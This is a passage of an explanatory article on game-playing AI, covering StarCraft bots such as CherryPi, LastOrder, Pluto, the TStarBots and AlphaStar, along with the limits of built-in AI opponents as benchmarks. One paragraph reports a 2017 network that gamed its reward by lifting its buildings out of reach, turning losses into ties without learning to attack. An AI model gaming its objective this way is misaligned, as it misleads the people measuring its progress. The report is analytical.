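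After the tournament, Gehring's team added a new opening and retrained the network against the latest bots, including SAIDA. CherryPi's win rate against SAIDA rose from 17% to between 55% and 60%. This gain measures strength against one known opponent, and the team does not report how much of it came from the hand-written opening. It suggests that CherryPi had lost partly because its network had not been trained against SAIDA. The other bots' developers had the same problem, but they had to work out counter-strategies themselves.

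LastOrder, from the Chinese video company Bilibili, relied on learning more heavily. Xu, Kuang and colleagues (2018), in *Macro Action Selection with Deep Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft*, trained an LSTM to choose the bot's macro actions. They used a method called Ape-X DQN, in which many copies of the game run at once and supply experience to a single network that estimates the value of each action. LastOrder trained against the bots from AIIDE 2017 and won 83% of its games against them, about the same as that year's winner, ZZZKBot. At AIIDE 2018 it finished 13th. (*Leveraging Transformers for StarCraft Macromanagement Prediction* (2021) puts it 11th of 25, which would fit if the organisers later removed two entries above it.)

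LastOrder's fall was probably mostly due to stronger competition, though it looks like the result of learning only to beat its training opponents. ZZZKBot entered again in 2018 with its old code and dropped from first to tenth, so the whole field had improved. LastOrder finished only three places below ZZZKBot even though, unlike ZZZKBot, it learned nothing between games. Steamhammer tried 17 openings against LastOrder and won 26 of 100 games without finding a reliable answer. Jay Scott, who wrote Steamhammer, got the impression that LastOrder could react well to many different situations.

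### Why no network played the whole game

CherryPi and LastOrder used networks for a few large decisions. For years, nobody brought a competitive network that gave every order itself.

One reason was the reward. A win or loss comes only at the end of a game, so it is hard to tell which earlier actions deserve credit for it. CherryPi's team avoided most of this difficulty. Their 2.8 million games contained 3.3 million random switches, little more than one per game, so each result could be traced fairly clearly to one decision. A network that acts every six frames makes about 2,900 decisions in a 12-minute game, and nearly all of them have a tiny effect on who wins. Learning from such games requires either far more of them or additional guidance, such as human replays.

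Brood War is also inconvenient to play millions of times. Blizzard never released its code, and in the setup that TorchCraftAI's *System Architecture* describes, a match between two copies of a bot needs two copies of StarCraft running in step. Games can run much faster than normal, but CherryPi used 2.8 million of them to learn one decision with 25 options. At 12 minutes each, about the average for the top two bots in the 2021 tournament, those games would take 64 years at normal speed.

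Once trained, a network still had to meet the time limits on the tournament's computers. In 2019 AIIDE used 12 machines, some of them virtual. A large network usually needs a graphics card to run fast enough, and bot authors could not count on having one.

The prizes were also small. In 2019, IEEE CoG, the successor to CIG, offered $500, $300 and $200. That would not have paid for much training, so a team needed another reason to take part, such as research or publicity. Large companies could get more of both from StarCraft II, where DeepMind was working. In *2019 AIIDE Starcraft AI Competition*, Churchill and Kelly (2019) pointed out that DeepMind had lost 761 million Canadian dollars in 2018, about twice their university's budget, and called it impossible to catch up with that scale.

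### From 2019 to 2025

Samsung and Facebook entered no new bots in AIIDE in 2019. Samsung also withdrew SAIDA, which the organisers would otherwise have entered again, and Bilibili withdrew LastOrder. Locutus and PurpleWave, which their programmers described as mostly rule-based, took the top two places. Churchill and Kelly judged that SAIDA would have finished third. If so, two independent programmers had overtaken Samsung's team within a year without using neural networks.

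Dan Gant, who wrote PurpleWave, also co-wrote CherryPi's build-order study. PurpleWave doesn't use the network from that study, but it has a related idea in scripted form. It combines openings, mid-game transitions and late-game armies, and learns from its results which combinations work.

The learned and data-mined bots of the following years had modest results. Krištofík and Hanková (2025), in *StarCraft strategy learning refinement using replay snapshotting*, extracted strategies from a large collection of replays by recording selected features of each game at important checkpoints, then wrote a bot to carry out these strategies. On the BASIL ladder, the bot won 56% of its games and consistently held rank C. This was a significant improvement on their earlier bots, but Locutus and Stardust won their tournaments with win rates of 90% or more, a large gap even allowing for the different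 opponents.

Steamhammer now has a trained component too, which Scott calls the evaluator and which learns from the bot's games. Scott leaves the training data out of downloads of *Steamhammer* because anyone who uses the code will either change the bot or face a different mix of opponents, and will have to retrain the evaluator. Steamhammer finished sixth of 11 at AIIDE 2025 with a 49% win rate (*tournament history*), but it is unclear whether that version used the evaluator.

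The version Scott submitted for AIIDE 2026 plays better than its predecessor but has a lower BASIL rating when playing a random race. Scott attributes the lower rating to opposing bots improving rapidly in recent months, probably because other authors now write code with AI.

### Pluto

The bot Pluto appeared in July 2026. According to its project page, a single neural network plays the whole game, both macro and micro, with any of the three races. It learned by self-play, training against copies of itself, so unlike CherryPi it did not need a collection of other people's bots.

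Pluto consists of two programs. A small one runs inside StarCraft and passes information through BWAPI to a larger one, which runs the network on an Nvidia graphics card. The network makes a decision every six frames, or about four times a second at normal speed. Each decision takes about 15 milliseconds on a modern card, around 6% of the time available, so the time limit that worried earlier authors is no longer much of an obstacle on this hardware. Without a suitable card, Pluto reports the problem in the game's chat and leaves after about ten seconds.

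The project page states that "there is no scripted play", but it also describes how Pluto chooses its opening. For each opponent, the bot keeps a file listing named builds and their wins and losses. Before a game, it picks a build with a bandit algorithm, the same kind of rule as UAlbertaBot's UCB-1 formula. Users can edit those numbers to steer Pluto towards a particular opening.

So the claim is fair if it means that the network gives all the orders during a game. It is less accurate as a description of Pluto's strategy, because a hand-written rule selects the opening. It is harder to judge how much the named builds restrict the network. Each comes with a "mask", which in reinforcement learning usually means a list of forbidden actions. If it means that here, the mask rules out some actions in advance, such as constructing a certain building early on. The mask could also be just a code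 for which of its own openings the network should use. In either case, Pluto reverses the arrangement in CherryPi, where a network chose the plan and hand-written rules carried it out.

Pluto's weights stay fixed while it competes, but its win counts grow, so its results may improve a lot over 100 games against the same opponent even if it plays no single opening better. Someone who knows the opponents could also fill in the counts beforehand, as Scott did for Steamhammer in 2021. To measure the network alone, a tournament host could clear the file of counts before every game and compare the results with those of a normal run.

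As of early December 2026, Pluto appears to have no published results on BASIL, at AIIDE 2026 or against Stardust, although it played bots written by language models at an event in October. The project page gives no win rates. Training by self-play does not guarantee that a network can handle other bots' strategies, since it may never have faced anything like ZZZKBot's rushes or Ximp's wall of cannons. AIIDE's source-code rule is also an obstacle, because Pluto's developers have so far released only the finished program.

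## The game's own computer opponent as a yardstick

Researchers can still test a bot without tournament results, like Pluto, against the computer opponent that comes with the game. Researchers have relied on this test most in StarCraft II, Blizzard's 2010 sequel, which has the same three races and a built-in AI with ten difficulty levels.

Despite its earlier reservations, Blizzard opened the game to researchers in August 2017. It and DeepMind released the StarCraft II Learning Environment (SC2LE), which lets programs start games, read their state and give orders. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds et al., 2017) presents the environment and the results of the first networks trained in it.

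### The ten levels

The built-in AI is a scripted bot that plays fairly at levels 1 to 7, from Very Easy to Elite, and cheats at the top three. At level 8, Cheat Vision, it sees the whole map despite the fog of war, and at level 9, Cheat Resources, it collects extra resources. Level 10, Cheat Insane, is the hardest. Extra income lets the bot build a bigger army, but a script still decides how to use it.

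*TStarBots* (Sun, Sun et al., 2018) reports that players on a StarCraft II forum estimated level 10 of the built-in opponent to be about as strong as a person in the Platinum or Diamond league. That would put it somewhere between the top 50% and the top 30% of ranked players.

Vinyals and colleagues considered the built-in AI a reasonable first opponent because it plays far better than random, needs little computing power and gives everyone the same baseline. It also comes with the game, and its easiest levels can show progress in a bot that would lose every game in a tournament. But Vinyals and colleagues warned that its strategies were "fairly narrow and thus easily exploitable".

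Human opponents are harder to arrange. Han, Xiong and Sun (2020) built a bot called TStarBot-X at Tencent but could not get it an official rank on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, because that required Blizzard's permission. They had it play against ranked human players instead.

### Networks that could not beat the easiest level

The networks of 2017 used an interface modelled on the one people use. They received a rough map of the whole battlefield and a detailed view of one part of it, both as grids of numbers, and they had to move the camera and select units before giving orders. With about 300 kinds of action and many places to click, they had roughly 100 million possible actions at each step. They acted every eight frames, or about 180 times a minute, a reasonable speed for an intermediate player.

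In the full game, the networks played against the easiest level of the computer opponent, with both sides playing Terran, on a map called Abyssal Reef. Vinyals and colleagues tried three network designs and ran each with 100 different training settings. Each run lasted 600 million decisions, or nearly seven years of play at the game's "fast" speed. No network learned to win even one game.

In some runs, the only reward came at the end: 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The most successful network used the Terrans' ability to lift their buildings and move them out of the enemy's reach. A player loses only when all their buildings are gone, and the researchers declared a tie after 30 minutes, so the easiest AI often ran out of time. The network had turned losses into ties without learning to attack, which would look like progress on a graph of average reward.

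Other runs used Blizzard's in-game score as the reward, so that the networks got feedback throughout the game. Mining raises this score and losing units lowers it, while training a new unit leaves it unchanged. Most networks left their starting workers mining and built nothing. Training another worker would have increased the score in the long run but brought no immediate reward.

Vinyals and colleagues also provided seven mini-games, each covering a small part of StarCraft II, and described the networks' play on them as comparable to a novice's. The table gives average scores for a novice (one of DeepMind's game testers), a grandmaster and the best of the three network designs. It also includes "random search", in which the researchers generated many networks with random weights and, without training any, kept the one that scored best.

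| Mini-game | Trained network | Random search | Novice | Grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a beacon | 26 | 25 | 26 | 28 |
| Collect mineral shards | 104 | 32 | 133 | 177 |
| Find and defeat Zerglings | 49 | 21 | 46 | 61 |
| Defeat Roaches | 101 | 51 | 41 | 215 |
| Defeat Zerglings and Banelings | 96 | 55 | 729 | 727 |
| Collect minerals and gas | 3,978 | 2,318 | 6,880 | 7,566 |
| Build marines | 6 | 8 | 138 | 133 |

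"Comparable to a novice" overstates how well the networks played. They matched or beat the novice in three of the mini-games, and in one of those, defeating Roaches (sturdy Zerg ground units), the novice's score was so low that an untrained network also beat it. In the mini-game closest to the full game, a player has to train workers, put up two kinds of building in the right order and then produce marines. The best trained network averaged six marines and the novice 138, so it is not surprising that the networks never won a full game.

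### An easier game in the same year

Facebook's researchers had more success with a game they had written themselves. *ELF* (Tian, Gong and colleagues, 2017) introduced MiniRTS, a small RTS game with resources, troop production, combat and fog of war. Their network beat the game's rule-based AI in more than 70% of full games.

Both teams used A3C, a standard reinforcement learning method that runs many copies of the game at once, so the difference probably comes mostly from the games. MiniRTS has far fewer kinds of units and buildings. It also ran at about 40,000 frames per second on each core of a laptop, while StarCraft II ran at between 200 and 700 on a full-sized map. Tian and colleagues could train a MiniRTS bot in a day on a single machine.

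Given results like these, "beats the built-in AI" is meaningless unless the reader knows the game. Vinyals and colleagues list one advantage of existing commercial games as being that researchers cannot make the challenge easier to suit their own algorithms. MiniRTS lacks this protection because the people who trained the network also designed the game. They planned to add a library of maps and bots for others to compete with, which would have made the game a better test.

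### TStarBots

In 2018 a team at Tencent built two bots for the full game of StarCraft II and tested them against all ten levels of the game's built-in opponent. TStarBot1 made its decisions with a neural network, and TStarBot2 followed hand-written rules. Both played only Zerg against Zerg on the map Abyssal Reef, with the fog of war on.

TStarBot1's network chose among macro actions, short scripts that each carry out one task, so it did not have to select units or click on the map. For example, the script for building a Roach Warren, which a player needs before producing Roaches, picked a random worker and a valid spot, then ordered the worker to build there. The network could choose this action only when the bot had the necessary resources and buildings.

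The team wrote 165 macro actions:

| Purpose | Number | What people had programmed |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 13 | Prerequisites, which worker builds, where it builds |
| Producing units | 22 | Prerequisites, which unit or larva to use |
| Upgrades | 27 | Prerequisites, which building to use |
| Gathering resources | 3 | Which workers to assign |
| Combat | 100 | Movement between zones, when to shoot and when to run |

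A combat action sends the soldiers in one zone of the map to attack another zone. Each soldier fires at the closest enemy and runs away when its health is low. To speed up training, the team kept only three of the 100 combat actions, which left the network with 68 actions in total. The network chose an action about every two seconds. Its inputs were unit counts, resources and its own recent actions, but not a map.

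TStarBot1 is therefore a hybrid bot. Its network had more freedom than CherryPi's because it could put together a build order instead of picking one from a list. But people had already written the game's rules and combat tactics into the bot.

In one of the team's control experiments, a program that picked hand-written macro actions at random scored 13.3% against the easiest level, with ties counted as half a win. The networks of 2017 had not won a game against that level after 600 million decisions. The two experiments used different races and interfaces, so the comparison is inexact, but the macro actions must account for a large part of the improvement. They were not enough on their own, since the random program scored zero against every other level.

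The team trained the network against levels 1, 2, 4, 6, 9 and 10, chosen at random for each game, and rewarded it only for the final result. They tried two standard algorithms: DDQN, which is related to LastOrder's method, and PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Training took one or two days on one graphics card and 3,840 processors. The PPO version took about 60,000 games to reach a 75% win rate against level 2, and about 7 million to reach the same rate against level 10.

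TStarBot2 has separate modules for strategy, production and combat, in the style of UAlbertaBot. Its unit-control rules are much more detailed than TStarBot1's. For instance, wounded Roaches burrow and move away to recover.

The table shows win rates in percent, based on 200 games per level for the learned versions and 100 for the scripted bot.

| Level | Random macro actions | TStarBot1, DDQN | TStarBot1, PPO | TStarBot2, rules |
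|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Very Easy | 13.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 Easy | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 Medium | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 Hard | 0 | 98.3 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 Harder | 0 | 95.0 | 99 | 100 |
| 6 Very Hard | 0 | 98.3 | 99 | 99 |
| 7 Elite | 0 | 97.0 | 90 | 99 |
| 8 Cheat Vision | 0 | 99.0 | 99 | 100 |
| 9 Cheat Resources | 0 | 95.8 | 97 | 98 |
| 10 Cheat Insane | 0 | 71.8 | 81 | 90 |

The bots differ clearly only at level 10, where the scripted one did best. Its nine-point lead over the PPO version may be due to chance, because two equally good bots would differ by that much about one time in twenty. Taken at face value, though, the results in the table show that the rules were slightly better than the network.

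When the two bots played each other, TStarBot1 always won. Sun and colleagues watched the games and found that TStarBot1 tended to attack early with Zerglings, and that TStarBot2 had no strategy for stopping a rush. The test was informal, and they do not say how many games were played, but the count matters less if one bot wins every time and the reason is visible in the games. Even at its highest level, the built-in AI evidently did not exploit TStarBot2's weakness against rushes often enough to reveal it.

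The layout of TStarBot2's first six Spine Crawlers, the Zerg's defensive structures, affected whether the bot survived a rush, so the team tried several layouts and chose a diamond. For TStarBot1, however, they treated building placement as a trivial decision and left it to random choice. Whether a decision is trivial depends on the opponent, so an action set that works well against the built-in AI may leave out a choice that a network would need against a better player.

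In another informal test, against players from the Platinum and Diamond leagues, TStarBot1 won two games and lost nine, and TStarBot2 won two and lost seven. If the forum's estimate of level 10 were right, bots that beat level 10 in more than 80% of games should have won most of these too. The estimate may be too high. People also probably adapted better than the built-in AI, since they beat TStarBot1 consistently once they worked out that it preferred the Zergling rush. Sun and colleagues blame the bot's lack of variety partly on the built-in AI, whose strategies are much more limited than those of human players.

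The experiment is a weak test of learning against scripting in general, because TStarBot2 also controlled its units better and used a different set of actions. The news site The Next Web described both bots as trained neural networks, though TStarBot2 was scripted.

### A Warcraft III opponent with adjustable income

TStarBot1 lost many of its early games to opponents far above its level. A recent project in Warcraft III, Blizzard's 2002 fantasy RTS game, avoided this by changing the built-in AI during training. *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026) describes the project's learned player, which the Reddit user ToraxXx presented on October 18, 2026. The learned player won 90% of its games against the "insane" AI, which sees the whole map and collects resources at twice the normal rate.

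The training program kept the learned player's win rate at about half by raising the AI's income when the player won more often and lowering it when the player lost more often. Evenly matched games are useful for reinforcement learning because their results carry the most information. A player that wins or loses every game can't learn from the results which of its actions were better than others.

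ToraxXx trained the player on a single desktop computer, while TStarBot1 used 3,840 processors, though for a different game. The player reads unit positions, health and other values directly as numbers, which takes much less computing than interpreting images of the screen. ToraxXx also credited work on making the game run faster. According to Voss, nobody had programmed a strategy into the player.

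The 90% is less impressive as a measure of skill because the player practised against the same AI it faced in the test. It could therefore learn that script's habits, as TStarBot1 had done over its 7 million games. Voss calls the method self-play, which might have exposed the player to other strategies, but does not say how many games the player played against copies of itself. The article also gives no race, map or number of test games, and mentions no matches against people or other bots.

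Adjusting the income could make a better test than the fixed levels. A researcher could raise the "insane" AI's income until the games were even, and report that income as the score instead of counting wins. Of two players that each win 99% of their games at double income, one might break even at three times the normal income and the other at five. ToraxXx's player would score somewhere above two. The score would still measure play against only one script, however, and an early rush might work at almost any income because the AI would have no time to spend the money.

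### How much a win is worth

The best argument for the built-in AI is that anyone can repeat the test. A researcher can play hundreds of games on an ordinary computer without having to find other opponents, and someone else can later play against the same opponent. In the Brood War tournaments, by contrast, UAlbertaBot's win rate fell because the other entrants improved.

Results against the built-in AI are hard to compare across years. Blizzard updates StarCraft II, and performance is not always comparable between versions of the game, according to the repository of WhiRL's *SMAC*, a set of small StarCraft II battles for testing learned teams. Researchers therefore need to use the same version, as well as the same race and interface. The networks of 2017 saw the game through a camera and acted 180 times a minute, while Tencent's bots received a list of every visible unit, could command individual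 units directly, and in TStarBot1's case acted 400 to 800 times a minute. Both groups used the built-in AI on Abyssal Reef, but the improvement from no wins to nearly 100% reflects both better learning and an easier task.

The computer opponent's levels are an unreliable scale of difficulty. TStarBot1's PPO version won 90% of its games against level 7 and 99% against the supposedly harder level 8. It did worse than the DDQN version against level 7 but better against level 10. Each figure comes from 200 games, so chance is unlikely to explain these differences. Training did not include level 7, which may be part of the reason, but it did not include level 8 either. A test against only one level could therefore have favored either algorithm, depending on the level chosen.

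The built-in opponent's predictability is a more serious problem. An announcement quoted in an online discussion among neovive and others describes an early DeepMind player that sent its workers to attack as soon as the game began, and won half its games against the "Insane" level this way. The attack requires no soldiers, no economy and almost no scouting, and if it fails the player has nothing left. Ranked by win rate, this player would be fairly close to the DDQN version of TStarBot1, which had learned to produce an army and won 72% of its games against the same level.

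Games against level 10 also can't measure how strong a player is once it is much better than level 10. A perfect record in 100 games shows that a player's true win rate is probably at least 97%, or an Elo lead of about 600 points, but the lead could be much larger. Other games have the same limit. Barriga's *Improving RTS Game AI by Supervised Policy* reports that basic reinforcement learning networks beat the highest difficulty level of Total War: Warhammer in medium-sized battles. DeepMind (2019) evaluated AlphaStar against human opponents on Battle.net instead.

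The built-in AI remains useful for testing weaker programs. A program that cannot beat level 1 cannot play the full game, whatever it scores on mini-games. The levels can also be used to measure a bot's progress during training. TStarBot1's PPO version reached a 75% win rate against level 4 after about 500,000 games, against level 6 after about 1.6 million, and against level 9 after about 4 million. Researchers later used the same levels to test language models.

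## AlphaStar against professional players and the ranked ladder

AlphaStar, which DeepMind developed in 2018 and 2019, is a learned policy for the full game of StarCraft II. A neural network gives all its orders, from training workers to pulling back damaged units. After learning only from recordings of human games, AlphaStar already beat Elite, the hardest level of the built-in AI that plays fairly, in 96% of games with Protoss on both sides. The built-in AI was therefore of little use for measuring it, so DeepMind tested it against people, first two professionals and then anonymous opponents on Battle.net.

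### Imitating human players

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how the final version of AlphaStar was trained. Its network receives a coarse map and a list of up to 512 units with their properties, and an LSTM carries information forward from earlier in the game. For each action, the network chooses what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before observing the game again. There are about $10^{26}$ options at each step.

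DeepMind's 2017 networks started with random weights and never won a game against the easiest level of the built-in AI. AlphaStar started with imitation learning instead. The team trained the network to predict each action humans took in 971,000 replays by players in the top 22%. Further training on 16,000 wins by very strong players raised its win rate against the built-in AI's Elite level from 87% to 96%. On Battle.net, the imitation-only version reached an average matchmaking rating (MMR, Blizzard's equivalent of Elo) of 3,699, higher than 84% of ranked players.

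At this stage, two components of the network together raised the win rate against Elite from 36% to 87%. One relates the units to one another, and the other places information about them on the map.

The network also received a summary of the strategy in each replay, which listed the first 20 buildings and units and what the player had built by the end. DeepMind could later give it a summary from a human game and train it to play in that style.

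### Reinforcement learning that keeps human strategies

Reinforcement learning came next, with the same reward for the final result as in 2017. Such training can easily narrow a network's play. Suppose a network controls ground units well but has hardly used aircraft. If it tries aircraft, it will probably handle them badly and lose, so training makes it less likely to use them again, even if a skilled player could win with them.

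AlphaStar's training penalised the network when its action probabilities moved away from those of a network trained to imitate human games. In some games, it also rewarded the network for following a strategy summary taken from a random human game. Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of each step in Protoss games on a single map. On their rating scale, a bot that never acts scores zero, and a 400-point lead means a somewhat lower win rate than the 91% it means in standard Elo.

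| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Built-in AI, Very Easy | 418 |
| Built-in AI, Elite | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning, starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategy summaries as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the network finished well below the easiest level of the built-in AI. Training it first to imitate human players raised it above that level, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points until the team added a penalty for departing from human play. Much of AlphaStar's strength therefore depended on staying close to how humans play while it improved.

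AlphaStar's network also estimates its chance of winning, and training uses this estimate to judge whether an action helped. During training, the estimate could draw on information about the opponent that is normally hidden. Trained with this information, AlphaStar won 82% of its games against a fixed set of opponents, compared with 22% without it. CherryPi's team had also used hidden information in training, with much smaller gains.

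### The league

The remaining problem was choosing training opponents. A network that plays only its latest copy can learn to beat that copy but lose the ability to beat older ones, so it may cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. Playing all earlier versions with equal frequency prevents this but wastes many games on opponents that the network always beats.

AlphaStar's training chose harder opponents more often. If $p_B$ is the network's probability of beating an old player $B$, it meets $B$ with probability

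$$\frac{(1-p_B)^k}{\sum_C (1-p_C)^k}$$

where the sum covers all the candidates and $k$ sets how strongly the choice favours difficult ones. Suppose $k$ is 2 and the network beats three old players in 90%, 50% and 10% of games. It then plays them in about 1%, 23% and 76% of its training games.

The team compared this method with plain self-play. A mixture of the two earned a rating of 1,540, only slightly above the 1,519 for self-play alone. The ratings hardly reflected how much the self-play network had forgotten. Against the most difficult of its own past versions, the mixture network won an average of 71% of games, while the self-play network won only 46%.

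Even good opponents may not look for a player's weaknesses, so DeepMind trained some networks specifically to do that. The full league had 12 networks in training, four for each race:

- One main agent per race tried to beat everyone. It spent 35% of its games on self-play and 50% on past players, chosen with the formula above. The other 15% went to old main agents that it could no longer beat and to past main exploiters.
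- One main exploiter per race played against the main agents. Once it beat all three in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation network, so that it could look for a new weakness.
- Two league exploiters per race looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat, including the other exploiters.

An exploiter's strategy can be useful without being good in general. For example, a risky early attack may work only against the current main agent, but the main agent will meet it again in training and have to learn a defence.

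Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The improvement in general skill may be somewhat smaller, because the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, and main agents trained with exploiters had already faced similar opponents.

The league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players. Each of the 12 networks used 32 of Google's specialised chips and played 16,000 games at once. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates that repeating the run would cost an independent researcher about $3.2 million, without counting failed experiments, tuning or evaluation.

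### Eleven games against two professionals

An earlier version of AlphaStar, which also learned from replays and then from a league, played DeepMind's first matches against professionals. On December 12, 2018, it beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0. Wünsch was a professional Zerg player but had to play Protoss, the only race this version knew. A week later AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the strongest Protoss players in the world, also 5–0. All ten games used one map, Catalyst.

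DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that the team drew the agents for each match from the league without replacement, so each professional faced a different agent in each of his five games. A weakness that MaNa found in one game might therefore be missing from his next opponent. This makes the match a fair test of the league's variety but a poor test of whether people could learn to beat any one of its agents.

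DeepMind announced the results on January 24, 2019, and MaNa played one more game live against a new version of AlphaStar. This version had to move a camera around the map as people do, and it had trained for only seven days. It relied on large numbers of Stalkers, which are mobile, ranged Protoss units. MaNa scouted carefully, harassed it in a way it handled badly, built a stronger army with heavily armoured Immortals, and won.

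*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) considers three explanations for AlphaStar's loss to MaNa: trouble with the camera, too little training, and flaws that every version shared but that MaNa needed several games to find. Korzekwa thinks the first two are more likely. The versions that beat TLO had trained for about as long as the one that lost to MaNa, and they lost 94% of their league games against the versions that later beat MaNa.

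The loss also shows a limit of DeepMind's internal ratings. DeepMind reported that its camera version had passed 7,000 MMR on the company's leaderboard, almost level with the version that saw the whole map. One loss doesn't show that this rating was wrong, but the rating came mainly from games against other agents in the league. If none of them harassed an opponent as MaNa did, the rating would not reflect a weakness against that tactic.

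### The ladder test

DeepMind changed several conditions before its next test.

| | December 2018 | Live game, January 2019 | Ladder, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Protoss | Protoss | All three |
| Maps | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| View of the map | All at once, with fog | Through a camera | Through a camera |
| Limit on actions | Looser | Looser | 22 per five seconds |
| League training | Up to 14 days | 7 days | 44 days |

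In July 2019, DeepMind and Blizzard announced that AlphaStar would play on the European ladder, where Battle.net pairs people of similar strength. Players could choose whether to take part, and most did. AlphaStar played under anonymous account names and had no information about who its opponents were.

DeepMind tested the imitation network, then a version from day 27 of league training, then the finished version. The team stopped the second test early because people had identified the accounts. For the last test, it spread the games over several accounts and calculated the ratings itself with Blizzard's formula.

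| Race | Wins in 30 games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 |

All three ratings were high enough for Grandmaster, the top league, and on average AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 active players on the European server. Thirty games is a small sample, so the true rating for Zerg could easily be 250 points higher or lower. Even 250 points lower, AlphaStar would still be in the top 0.5%.

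The result does not show that AlphaStar could beat the best professionals. Vinyals and colleagues checked their rating calculation on TLO's last 200 matches and got 6,334. Under their formula, TLO would win about 54% of games against the Protoss version and 81% against the Zerg one. Korzekwa had guessed from replays that AlphaStar would not be the favourite in a rematch. Korzekwa (2020) nevertheless dates superhuman StarCraft play to 2018, with a caveat about speed. If superhuman means better than the best people under similar physical limits, the ladder ratings don't support that date.

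The test covered fewer maps than the ladder. Blizzard had changed the ladder's maps a few weeks earlier, and rather than retrain AlphaStar, DeepMind tested it only on the four maps kept from the old set of seven. The test therefore did not measure how AlphaStar would play on a new map, although human players on the ladder had to adapt to the change.

### Did AlphaStar win through speed?

Many spectators thought that the December matches were unfair. Their main complaints concerned AlphaStar's speed, its precision and its view of the map.

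DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and that it reacted about 350 milliseconds after seeing something. On these figures, AlphaStar was slower than its opponents.

Average actions per minute (APM) are misleading here because people issue many commands that do nothing. Korzekwa found that in the second game between AlphaStar and MaNa, MaNa peaked at 615 APM and AlphaStar at 495. But MaNa reached his peak early on, by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, when nearly every command mattered. In a quick check, Korzekwa added pointless commands to a game against the built-in AI and averaged 130 APM instead of 50, with about the same success.

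Korzekwa then examined 15 professional replays in five-second intervals. In combat, professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 APM, and Korzekwa could not confirm any case above about 450. Against MaNa, AlphaStar exceeded 400 APM in combat 14 times and 500 APM six times. In each of its five wins, its combat APM peaked at almost 500 or higher. Korzekwa, who was not an expert player, judged by eye which commands belonged to combat, so the exact limits are uncertain. But the gap is large enough that speed probably had a substantial effect on the match.

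Five days after its announcement, DeepMind added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of either professional. DeepMind had concluded in the announcement that AlphaStar won through better decisions, mainly because the camera version was almost as strong in the league. That comparison gives some evidence about the effect of the camera but very little about the effect of speed, since the camera version's league opponents could also act very fast.

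For the ladder, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds. DeepMind counts selecting units, choosing a command and picking a target as one action, while the game may count it as three, so the limit allows up to about 790 APM by the game's count. In practice AlphaStar was much slower. Playing Terran, it peaked at 571 effective actions per minute, while its opponents peaked at 873. In the ladder replays Korzekwa looked at, AlphaStar's peaks reached at most 380 APM and did not come in combat. These replays are better evidence than the comparison with opponents' overall peaks because, as before, people's fastest moments may come from repeated production commands.

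In the training experiments, halving the limit on action speed lowered AlphaStar's rating only from 1,540 to 1,536. Removing the limit lowered the rating to 1,392, possibly because training then refined how the network fought battles instead of teaching it more strategies. So the final version did not need extreme speed to do well, at least against other AlphaStar players.

AlphaStar can't misclick a unit, because it specifies the unit it wants directly, while a person has to move a mouse to a small, moving target. The ladder version kept this advantage, although it picked locations on a grid of 256 by 256 squares. Vinyals and colleagues say that the grid made it less accurate than people within the camera view and more accurate outside it. It could also select any group of units anywhere on the map, and it received some facts that people have to work out or remember, such as an enemy unit's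 upgrades and how soon that unit can fire again.

TLO described AlphaStar's control as excellent but within what a person could theoretically achieve. His opinion is useful because he had played against the earlier version, but he also advised DeepMind on the limits and is an author of the study. DeepMind's changes addressed the complaint about precision less well than the other complaints.

In the December matches, AlphaStar saw everything outside the fog of war at once, without moving a camera, so it could fight in several places at the same time. DeepMind replied that AlphaStar had switched its attention between areas about 30 times a minute, much like the professionals. But AlphaStar could still see an area in detail after switching away from it, which a human player can't do.

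The later camera removed most of this advantage. AlphaStar had to use actions to move it, and some commands worked only on the visible part of the map. AlphaStar received little more than the owner and position of enemy units outside the camera view, much as a person sees only dots on a small overview map. An imitation network won 87% of its games against Elite with the camera restriction and 96% without it.

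*Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, still mentions the single map and the different interface when it describes the 2018 matches. The ladder result is a better basis for comparing AlphaStar with people because its conditions were much closer to those of a human game.

### Scripted bots and repeated play

Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar against people, the built-in AI and other networks from their own project. They report no games against the best scripted bots, even though StarCraft II had an active bot ladder at the time. AlphaStar would probably have beaten most of those bots, since none had come close to professional level. But some bots issued tens of thousands of commands a minute. AlphaStar rarely faced such fast play in training, and its own limit of 22 actions every five seconds would have made it harder to counter. The result would also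 have depended on whether the bots had the same limit.

The ladder games are weak evidence of how AlphaStar would do against people who could study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". Opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar, so they had no reason to try strategies that work against computers, and few could have practised against the same version.

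There are signs that practice against AlphaStar would have helped its opponents. In replays that people attributed to AlphaStar, Korzekwa saw it trap its own units behind buildings, crowd its army into dangerous passages and continue with plans that were not working. MaNa said of the final version that "I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses". But the exploiters were trained for 44 days to find such weaknesses, and their results against the main agents got worse over time. The main agents also improved against networks outside the league that DeepMind had trained to follow 17 unusual strategies, such as attacking with defensive cannons. This is some evidence that AlphaStar's training carried over to strategies from outside the league.

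### OpenAI Five meets the public

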